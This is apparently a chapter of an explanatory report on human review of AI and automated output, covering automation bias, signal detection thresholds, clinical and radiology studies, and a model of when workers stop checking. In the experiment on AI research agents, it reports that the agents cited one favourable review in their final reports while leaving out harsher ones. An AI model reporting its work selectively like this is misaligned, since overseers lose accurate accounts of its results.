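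Splitting also helps when two people disagree. Suppose the client in the settlement example must prove that the other side was careless and that the carelessness caused the loss. Both lawyers put the chance of proving carelessness at 80%. One puts the chance of then proving the cause at 75%, which gives 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% overall. The other puts it at 87.5%, which gives 70%. They can see that they disagree only about the cause of the loss, so they can focus on the engineer's report instead of rereading the whole file.

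The judgement is now narrower, but someone must still decide how convincing a jury will find the engineer's report, and the lawyers may disagree about that even after rereading it. The arithmetic can also make the result look more certain than its parts. A letter that multiplies two guesses to reach 70% may seem more rigorous than one that guesses 70% directly, although its guesses may be no better.

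*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (Feng and Liu, 2026) describes a similar boundary in research through a framework by Zhang, which sorts social science tasks by how far they can be turned into explicit steps and how much they depend on expert judgement that is hard to make explicit. Zhang concludes that AI agents are good at speed and coverage but struggle with original theory and with a field's unwritten knowledge. Splitting a task works well for the explicit steps but less well for deciding which steps matter, since that decision is often part of the unwritten knowledge.

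### Good engineering and poor research

Kirgis and colleagues tested both kinds of work in an experiment with AI agents, systems in which a language model carries out long tasks using tools such as a web browser and a programming environment. They obtained two papers submitted to NeurIPS but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built to handle.

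An agent received the research question behind each paper but not the paper itself. It had six days (including a one-day extension), $3,000 to run the model Claude Opus 4.8, further credit for experiments, and internet access. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would. These reviewers could not look up the right answer either, but they had spent months on the question.

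The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People fixed one bug in the agent software, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the experiments. The literature reviews impressed both reviewers, who also said that the agents' initial ideas resembled their own early approaches.

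They nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested promising ideas on small datasets, some made up or selected by hand, and abandoned the ideas when the tests failed. One paper concluded from a few unsuccessful attempts that nothing inside the model could provide the signal the agents were looking for. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

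In Reason's terms, the main failures were mistakes rather than slips. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours to explore different approaches, but settled on one after five hours. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither paper met the standard of the agents' own automated reviewer. The researchers found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents had supplied code to reproduce the findings. A reviewer who checked only whether the numbers were genuine would probably have found little to object to.

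Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, which would have led to rejection without review. Anyone could have found this error by counting pages, but fixing it would have left the research just as weak.

Each agent could also send its draft to three outside reviewing tools and to a separate automated reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the automated reviewer never recommended acceptance. Its comments included many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, such as that the examples were hand-picked.

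The agents had difficulty weighing the comments. The human reviewers treated a few faults as fatal, but the automated reviews listed the same faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents needed to rethink the experiments, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. One outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports despite harsher reviews from other tools. Even with a complete list of faults, someone still had to judge which ones undermined the whole paper.

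The results count against the claim that errors of judgement can never be detected. The two reviewers saw the faults clearly and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. But few reviewers have spent months on the problem under review. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a conference reviewer with a few hours and no stake in the question might not establish whether a finding is correct, new and useful.

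The reviewers may also have been too harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own solutions. The sample is tiny, and research at a leading conference demands more originality than most professional work. Still, the researchers repeated the experiment on one question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different agent software, and found nearly all the same failures.

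The researchers had asked twelve of their collaborators to predict the results. The median prediction gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that earned at least a weak acceptance. Eleven of the collaborators also predicted how the agents would fail. Nine expected them to get stuck on technical errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. Most also correctly expected the agents to lack creativity and judgement. Even specialists were therefore only partly right about where to look for errors, and a reviewer who shared their expectation about technical errors would have spent time checking the part of the work that the agents did best.

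The automated reviews rejected the same papers as the experts, but the test included no good papers. A tool that rejected everything would have achieved the same result, so the experiment cannot show how often the automated reviewer would reject a good paper.

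## How many errors professionals catch when they review

In experiments, professionals who review a system's output often miss more than half of its errors. The share they miss varies with the task, the reviewer's experience and how often the system errs. People also overlook errors when they work alone, so experimenters have to compare reviewers who have the system with similar people who do not to measure its influence.

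### Automation bias, complacency and reasonable trust

Automation bias is accepting a system's suggestion instead of searching for information oneself. It can lead a doctor to prescribe an unsafe drug because no warning appeared, which researchers call an omission error, or to withhold a safe drug because of a mistaken warning, which they call a commission error. Here the terms describe what the doctor does, not what is missing or false in a text.

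Complacency is a more general loss of vigilance. Challen and colleagues write that people are least likely to catch an imperfect system's errors when the system has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

Relying on a tool is not in itself a bias, and it is reasonable if people make fewer errors with the tool than alone and rely on it less where it is known to be weak. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies of decision aids, mainly in healthcare, and found that most reported better overall performance with the aid, even though aids also introduce new errors.

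Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, measured both the benefit of correct prescribing alerts and the bias towards trusting the software when it is wrong. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was clearly unsafe for them. The prescribing software gave no alerts for three patients and a correct alert about the unsafe medicine for another three. For the other three, it missed the unsafe medicine and raised a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always double-check them in the software's built-in drug reference.

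| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe medicine | Students wrongly left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Incorrect | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Of the errors that the software missed, the students missed 77.8%, but they would have missed about half without the software. The difference of 28.7 percentage points is the effect of automation bias.

A system can have a large overall benefit even when users detect few of its errors. Suppose the alerts were correct for 90% of unsafe prescriptions and wrong for the rest. At the rates in the table, students would miss 0.9 × 8.3% + 0.1 × 77.8%, or about 15%, of unsafe prescriptions, compared with 49% when working alone. Even if they missed every error the software missed, they would still miss only about 17%. If the alerts were correct for less than about 41% of unsafe prescriptions, however, students would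 do worse with the software than without it.

The students had little experience (only 5.8% had any training in electronic prescribing), and no patient would suffer from their mistakes. They also made 314 errors unrelated to the planted ones, mostly copying mistakes. The usual formula for residual error assumes that a reviewer adds no errors, which was clearly untrue here.

### Sensitivity and threshold

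Two reviewers who are equally good at telling correct outputs from wrong ones can still have different detection rates, because one may need more evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity from their threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious the reviewer must be before flagging an output.

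In the simplest version of the theory, each output gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, which can be expressed as a number. Correct outputs have an average of 0 and wrong outputs an average of d′. Both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The two curves overlap, so some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones, and no threshold separates them perfectly. If c is the threshold and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then:

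- false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)
- detection rate = Φ(d′ − c)

A reviewer with d′ = 1.5 who flags 10% of good work has a threshold of 1.28 and detects Φ(0.22), or about 59%, of errors. If the same reviewer flags only 2% of good work, the threshold rises to 2.05 and the detection rate falls to Φ(−0.55), or about 29%. Among 1,000 outputs of which 100 are wrong, the reviewer catches about 59 errors and raises 90 false alarms at the first threshold, compared with about 29 errors and 18 false alarms at the second.

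| Sensitivity (d′) | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Errors missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 59% | 41 |
| 1.5 | 2% | 29% | 71 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 22% | 78 |

The last row shows a reviewer who faces errors that look much like good work, such as a real case with a plausible but wrong description. Telling this reviewer to be more suspicious would not help much, because getting back to a detection rate of 59% with a d′ of 0.5 would mean flagging about 39% of the good work. Raising sensitivity requires better evidence, such as the source document.

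The best threshold depends on how common errors are. Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 1.5 wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. This reviewer should flag an output only when it is more likely to be wrong than right. If p is the share of outputs that are wrong, the threshold is:

c = d′ ÷ 2 + ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

When half of all outputs are wrong, the threshold is 0.75 and the detection rate is 77%. When one in ten is wrong, the threshold rises to 2.21 and the detection rate drops to 24%. When one in a hundred is wrong, the detection rate is about 1%. So even a careful reviewer can miss almost every rare error by treating missed errors and false alarms as equally bad.

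Professionals seldom have reason to treat missed errors and false alarms alike, because an unnecessary second look usually does less harm than an error that reaches a patient or a court. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm and one output in ten is wrong, the greater harm of a miss exactly offsets the rarity of errors. The best threshold is then 0.75 again, and the reviewer should accept a false-alarm rate of 23% to catch 77% of the errors.

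### Rare errors

People raise their threshold for reporting a target when targets are rare. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to missed rare targets in searches such as those for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In one artificial baggage-screening task, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets missed rose fourfold when targets appeared in 1% of trials instead of 50%. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

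*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches for rare targets (present in 1% to 30% of trials) and searches for targets present in about half of trials. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one. This threshold rose by 1.80 on a standardised scale where 0.8 conventionally counts as large. Sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from harmless objects, barely changed, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and security officers.

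The effect was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. If targets are rare, people are nearly always told that there was nothing to find, so they probably learn to expect nothing. Doctors who sign notes rarely get such immediate feedback, so the effect may be smaller in clinics than in laboratory studies. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find little effect. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had enough data to include.

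Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 members of the public searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention. This may be compatible with the statistics on thresholds, because someone who answers "nothing there" out of habit while their mind wanders will report fewer real targets and raise fewer false alarms, just like someone with a higher threshold. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, since a person who is not paying attention cannot simply decide to be more suspicious.

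These experiments use pictures, and reading a legal brief or a clinic note is a different task. If the same effect occurs with text, it would explain how reviewers can catch a smaller share of the errors after a developer makes a system more accurate, even though neither the reviewers nor the remaining errors have changed.

### Primary care doctors and drafted replies

Some American clinics use language models to draft replies to patients' online portal messages. The doctor is supposed to read and correct each draft before sending it. Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this work in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each handled 18 patient messages with AI drafts, four of which contained errors.

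Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians. On average, a physician missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician corrected all four.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes four drafts with errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and only five physicians dealt with that error.

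For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent it unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in place. A clinic that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have been wrong about those physicians.

Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% said the drafts were safe to use. Nearly all of the physicians had just approved a faulty message, and they had no way of knowing they had done so.

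The study measures a detection rate, but it can't show how many of the misses were due to automation bias. That would require a second group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, since some of them might also have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug. The sample is also small. If the 20 physicians were a random sample, 13 misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of about 43% to 82%. As in other planted-error studies, the physicians knew they were in a study, and errors were frequent (22% of the drafts).

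### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal to highly suspicious of cancer. The supposed system suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and a wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

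| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a test using only those cases would have shown almost no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. The least experienced group was also significantly more likely than the others to follow the system when it suggested too high a category, which could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

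All the ratings came from radiologists who had seen a suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms they would have rated correctly alone. The fall from 79.7% to 19.8% therefore doesn't measure harm compared with having no system. The researchers also decided which suggestions would be wrong. The results show how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions, but not how often a real product would make them, or whether it would make them on the images that radiologists also find difficult.

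AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study of this bias, in which the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. Readers were also less likely to look at these cancers, and looked at them for less time. At least some of the errors therefore occurred during the search, before the readers had anything to weigh against the AI's result.

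Experience can protect against AI errors much more than it did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers rated the scans normal 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60.0% to 46.7%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63.3%.

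That is a good result for the experts, though each percentage comes from just 30 ratings. The task may also have favoured them, because an expert can look at the spot the AI wrongly marked and recognise a normal variation. When the AI misses something, the reader has to search the whole image unaided.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a study of radiology residents, residents sometimes changed a rating after seeing the AI's output because it had pointed out a finding they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who changes a rating because of an overlooked finding has gone back to the image, so the new rating can still be right even if the AI's suggestion is wrong.

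### Wrong advice from language models

An image classifier gives a short suggestion, while a language model can give a diagnosis and reasons for it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a leading language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice. Teaching doctors that models can be wrong does not make a particular wrong answer easier to recognise. A review by Sánchez (2026), *Augmentation or erosion?*, covers a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians whom the researchers had trained in AI literacy.

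The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI support reportedly raised their probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while incorrect support pushed accuracy below what they achieved alone. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, because a probability can't rise tenfold unless it starts at 10% or less.

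Reviewers' confidence is also an unreliable guide to when they can skip a check. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work less demanding, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

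Doctors may also defer too little. In another randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%, so physicians would presumably have done better by copying its answers. Those who had GPT-4 may have asked it poor questions, or rejected good advice because it conflicted with their own first diagnosis. The medical students in the prescribing experiment also rejected good advice when they overrode 8.3% of the correct alerts, often on the grounds that the patient regularly took the drug.

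A reviewer can err by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice. Encouraging reviewers to trust the system less in general would reduce the first error but increase the second, because it only changes their threshold for accepting advice. Reviewers need to get better at telling good advice from bad, which in signal detection terms means higher sensitivity.

### Whether harder checks mean more bias

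One explanation for automation bias is that people defer to a system when checking it is hard. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the research and found the bias both when people had several tasks at once and when they had only one. Psychologists who studied pilots and plant operators had mostly thought that it arose only with several tasks. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the system's answers were complex to check.

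The finding comes from comparing studies that differed in much more than how difficult the checking was. Lyell and Coiera warn that researchers report automation bias in very different ways and that few tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

The prescribing experiment tested the idea more directly but was inconclusive. Some patients came with a list of six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and others with a list of 17, including eight medicines. When the alerts were wrong, students missed the unsafe medicine 79.2% of the time on the short lists and 75.0% on the long ones. Interrupting students with a dose calculation made no clear difference either. But without alerts, they missed it 45.8% of the time on the short lists and 48.3% on the long ones. The longer lists were apparently not much harder to check, so the experiment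 provides little evidence about what happens when checking is harder.

Reviewers can miss an error even when it is easy to check for. Lyell and colleagues cite experiments in which some people opened all the information they needed to recognise a wrong recommendation and accepted it anyway, an effect known as looking but not seeing. A firm that records whether its staff opened the source document would count these people as having checked. Other reviewers deliberately skip checks that take too long.

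### Doctors who did better with a system

The best results come from large trials of doctors using real systems on real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and their reading workload was 44% lower.

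Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard method. An interim analysis of 80,033 women found a false-positive rate of 1.5% both with and without AI support. Cancers found between screening rounds, many of which a reader might have caught earlier, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without.

In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the help of software that marked suspicious spots on the live video, compared with 40.4% without it.

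MASAI does not contradict Dratsch and colleagues. It measured how many cancers the radiologists and the system found together, whereas the mammography experiment measured what radiologists did when the system was wrong. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may have accepted many of the system's mistakes and still done better overall, just as the medical students would have with alerts that were right 90% of the time. The trial's results do not show how many of the system's errors its radiologists corrected.

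The trials involved a narrow task in which the software points to a place in an image and a specialist looks at it, often within seconds. Sánchez concludes that AI assistance has improved doctors' performance in detection tasks like these but not in open-ended diagnosis, where the evidence comes from the single GPT-4 trial. Most of the work professionals now get from language models is closer to open-ended diagnosis.

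### Hiring, programming and law

Research on automation bias developed mainly in aviation and healthcare, according to *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring. Another hiring experiment, *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, tested whether instructions make people check an automated system more. Before using the system to select personnel, some participants learned that it could make errors, others learned that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group learned neither.

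In the first task, people warned about errors spent an average of 74 seconds and made 22 clicks on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 seconds and 12 clicks in the control group. But they spent only 121 seconds on the less detailed pages at the same level, compared with 234 in the control group. The warning may have changed where people looked more than how much. Each group had around 30 people, who differed enormously from one another, and time spent on a page is a poor measure of errors caught. Those told that they were responsible behaved much more like the control group, which gives some reason to doubt that requiring a signature makes people review a document carefully.

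For programming, the best figures come from the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which student evaluators caught 52% to 70% of the wrong programs. They caught a larger share of errors than the physicians reviewing drafted replies, but their only task was to decide whether each program was correct. A programmer who wants to finish a feature may check less carefully.

For lawyers, Charlotin's database can't supply a detection rate, because nobody counts the false citations that they find and delete before filing.

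### What doctors notice in their own notes

Blease and colleagues surveyed British general practitioners about their work with real patients, which removes some of the doubts about simulations. Of the 141 who used an AI scribe, 41% said they corrected nearly all of its notes, while 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. They associated errors most with consultations involving several people (38%), complex medical histories (35%) and patients whose first language was not English (31%).

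The survey covers only the errors that doctors noticed, so their estimates could mislead in either direction. A low estimate could come from a careless doctor or an excellent scribe. Suppose a doctor notices errors in 20% of notes. That is the true rate only if the doctor catches every faulty note. If the doctor catches just a third of them, as the physicians did with the drafted replies, 60% of notes are faulty and 40% of all notes enter the record uncorrected.

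The number of errors doctors notice in different kinds of consultation doesn't reliably show where scribes make the most errors. Doctors may notice more errors in complex histories because scribes make more of them, or because doctors read those notes more carefully. When patients speak another language, doctors may notice too few errors because they miss the interpreter's mistakes.

Most users were satisfied. More than half rated the notes better than standard documentation, and 80% said they spent less time on paperwork. But one doctor complained that the scribe made every consultation look the same, which made reviewing the notes less meaningful.

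## What checking costs and when reviewers stop

Reviewers sometimes miss errors because they have decided, often reasonably, that another look is not worth the effort. The verification cost of an output is the time, skill and access needed to check whether it is right. A lawyer can look up a case in a minute, but a doctor checking whether a clinic note is complete may have to listen to the whole visit again.

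Delegating a task saves time only if checking and correcting the output is quicker than doing the task. If the system produces its draft instantly, then on average:

time saved = time to do the task − time to check the draft − (share of drafts that need correcting × time to correct one)

Suppose a memo takes a lawyer 60 minutes to write, checking a draft takes 20 minutes, and three drafts in ten need another 60 minutes of work. The extra work averages 18 minutes per memo, so the lawyer saves 60 − 20 − 18 = 22 minutes. If checking takes 45 minutes, the lawyer loses an average of three minutes per memo. A lawyer who skips the check saves the full hour but signs a memo with whatever errors the draft contains.

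### Are the most useful tasks the hardest to check?

Feng and Liu claim that the tasks most worth delegating are the hardest to verify. They argue that reviewing someone else's 200-line script takes more concentration than writing it, because the writer understands the logic along the way while the reader has to reconstruct it. Checking therefore takes more effort as the reasoning gets deeper, as well as when the work gets longer. They expect tired researchers with deadlines to skim and miss plausible errors.

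This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it has clear exceptions. Factoring, for example, is well worth delegating but takes almost no effort to check. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may have to try 23 divisions, one for each prime up to 83, before finding 83 × 97. Checking that answer takes one multiplication. The difference is much larger for big numbers. A computer can multiply two 500-digit primes almost instantly, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product.

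Crossword answers are also easier to check than to find, though the check is less exact. A solver may spend ten minutes on "Flower of London" in six letters, but anyone who sees THAMES can tell that it fits, because a river flows. The crossing words provide a second check.

How much work checking takes also depends on what the reviewer needs to know. A dispatcher can confirm that a system's proposed delivery route is under 100 kilometres long by adding up the distances. To confirm that no shorter route exists, the dispatcher may have to rule out a vast number of alternatives.

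The choice of a statistical method is closer to what Feng and Liu mean. Suppose researchers try a new reading course in ten schools, compare them with ten others, and test 100 pupils in each. A language model analyses the scores as if the 2,000 pupils were independent. Anyone who reruns the calculation will get the same result, but the method doesn't account for the fact that pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores. If the correlation between scores within a school is 0.1, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1 = 10.9. That leaves the equivalent of about 183 independent pupils, so a result that looked convincing may be due to chance.

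To notice this, a reviewer must know how the researchers assigned the course and why that matters, and choosing the right method takes the same knowledge. Feng and Liu conclude that the reviewer does nearly as much mental work as they would without the system. Reviewing can still take less time, since a statistician could reject this analysis a minute after learning about the schools, even if the code took a day to write. Approving a good analysis takes longer because the reviewer can't stop after ruling out one fault, whereas finding one fatal fault is enough to reject an analysis.

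The claim also depends on what makes a task worth delegating. Many tasks are indeed hard to check if the only criterion is that they take a long time to do. But if delegating has to save time after checking is counted, tasks that take more work to check are less worth delegating, which is one argument for choosing tasks by how easily people can check them.

### A worker who chooses how hard to check

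Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a mathematical model to work out when a rational worker would stop checking. The worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI system and, if so, how much effort to spend checking the output. A worker who finds an error discards the output and does the task personally. The probability that the task succeeds is:

p = (1 − d) × p_w + d × p_a + d × (1 − p_a) × φ(s) × p_w

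- d is the probability that the worker delegates the task.
- s is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1.
- p_w is the worker's probability of success when working alone.
- p_a is the system's probability of success.
- φ(s) is the worker's detection rate for the system's errors at effort s.

The three terms cover the three ways to succeed: the worker does the task correctly, the system does it correctly, or the worker catches the system's error and then does the task correctly.

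Detection rises with effort, but at a diminishing rate. In the paper's main example, the share of errors caught at effort s is φ(s) = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs), where α is the worker's checking ability. A worker with an ability of 0.5 catches a third of the errors at half the maximum effort and half of them at the maximum.

In the example, the worker gains 8 points for a success and loses 6 for a failure. The worker also loses 5 × (1 − β) points for doing a task, where β is the worker's efficiency, and s points for checking, but none for using the system. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone, and the system 65%.

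With an efficiency of 0.5, the effort of doing the task subtracts 2.5 points. Working alone is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2 points on average. Delegating without checking is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1 points. The worker delegates even though more tasks fail, because the effort saved is worth more than the lost successes.

The worker then decides how much to check. Catching an error gives the worker a 75% chance of turning a failure into a success, a difference of 14 points, but redoing the task costs 2.5. Each error caught is therefore worth 0.75 × 14 − 2.5 = 8 points. Since 35% of outputs are wrong, the net benefit of checking is:

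0.35 × 8 × φ(s) − s = 2.8 × φ(s) − s

A worker with a checking ability of 0.1 would gain only 0.56 points for each point of effort, even from the first bit of checking, so this worker checks nothing and succeeds 65% of the time.

For a worker with an ability of 0.5, φ(s) simplifies to s ÷ (1 + s), and the net benefit is highest when (1 + s)² = 2.8, so s is about 0.67. The formula for s in the paper's details does not match the paper's detection function, so this value comes from maximising the benefit directly. The worker catches about 40% of the errors, and total success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.402 × 0.75, or about 75.6%.

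The employer in the example gains 14 points from a success, loses 12 from a failure, and bears 30% of the worker's costs.

| Worker with efficiency 0.5 | Success | Worker's average points | Employer's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 75.0% | 2.00 | 6.75 |
| Delegates, checking ability 0.1 | 65.0% | 3.10 | 4.90 |
| Delegates, checking ability 0.5 | 75.6% | 3.55 | 7.34 |

Both workers gain from the system, but the employer gains only if the worker is good at checking. At this efficiency, a worker starts to check at an ability of about 0.18 but needs about 0.47 to succeed as often as they would alone. Workers in between check the output and still do worse than they would alone. Telling the weaker worker in the table to check harder would not be enough, since maximum effort would raise their success rate only to about 69%.

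### Better systems and less checking

If the system improves, it makes fewer errors for the worker to find, so checking pays less. For the worker with an ability of 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| System's success rate | Checking effort | Errors caught | Total success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.67 | 40% | 75.6% |
| 80% | 0.26 | 21% | 83.1% |
| 85% | 0.10 | 9% | 86.0% |
| 87.5% | 0 | 0% | 87.5% |
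| 90% | 0 | 0% | 90.0% |

Above 87.5%, even the first bit of checking takes more effort than it is worth to the worker, so the worker stops. Total success is still higher than when the worker caught 40% of the errors, so a fall in checking does not by itself mean that the work has got worse.

A more accurate system can lower the success rate of someone who used to do the task alone. Suppose a worker has an efficiency of 0.75 and a checking ability of 0.1, and loses only 1.25 points by doing the task. When the system succeeds 65% of the time, delegating lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 points, so the worker prefers to do the task. If the system improves to 70%, delegating loses only 0.7 points, so the worker hands over the task without checking, and the worker's success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

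Huang and colleagues emphasise that such changes can be abrupt. A slight improvement in the system can move a worker from never delegating to always delegating, so an employer may see no warning in the worker's earlier behaviour.

### Assumptions of the delegation model

Huang and colleagues chose illustrative values to make the different kinds of behaviour visible, and they do not estimate how often each occurs. Their basic model also leaves out several things that would matter in practice.

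The calculation assumes, for example, that there are no false alarms. If the worker with an ability of 0.5 also rejected 10% of the system's correct outputs and redid them, a quarter of those would become failures. Success would fall from 75.6% to about 73.9%, slightly below what the worker achieves alone.

The model also assumes that a worker who catches an error is as likely to succeed on that task as on any other. But a system often fails on hard tasks, which are probably hard for people too. If the worker could fix only half of the errors found, the same amount of checking would give a success rate of about 72%.

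Workers in the basic model also know exactly how accurate the system is, but Huang and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. If our worker believed that the system was right 70% of the time when the true figure was 65%, they would check less and succeed about 74.3% of the time. Other extensions allow for tasks of varying difficulty, partial delegation, several rounds of checking, and corrections that take less effort because they reuse some of the system's output. In each case, the system still helps some workers and harms the results of others.

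The model covers one worker and one task, and assumes that the worker's checking ability never changes. But people may learn a system's typical errors, or lose skill because they no longer do the task themselves. Automation bias is the rival explanation for why people accept wrong outputs, and the model does not include it. Its worker neglects to check only because checking is not worth the effort, so the model shows that such neglect can be rational but not that it usually is.

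Huang and colleagues use one clinician's results from a chest X-ray experiment to show how to fit the model to data. They counted a case as a success only if the diagnosis matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The clinician succeeded in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI, and the AI alone succeeded in 36.8%. From these rates, they infer that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors.

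That estimate is very fragile. There were only 38 cases, so the percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 successes, and the inferred detection rate depends on a difference of one case. The researchers also excluded cases where the clinician wrongly overrode the AI, because the model does not allow for them. The clinician took longer with the AI than without it, and the researchers got the lower time used in the model by subtracting an estimate of the time spent entering answers. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of the method rather than a test of the theory.

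### A company that set out to double its output

One extension limits a worker's time. If the worker with a checking ability of 0.5 can use at most 0.6 points on a task, checking effort falls from 0.67 to 0.6 and success falls to about 74.8%, just below the unaided rate. The worker can't go back to working alone, because doing the task takes 2.5 points. An output target can create this kind of pressure.

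He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company that wanted to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed per month. Its chief technology officer set this target in June 2025. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

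The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of this increase was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

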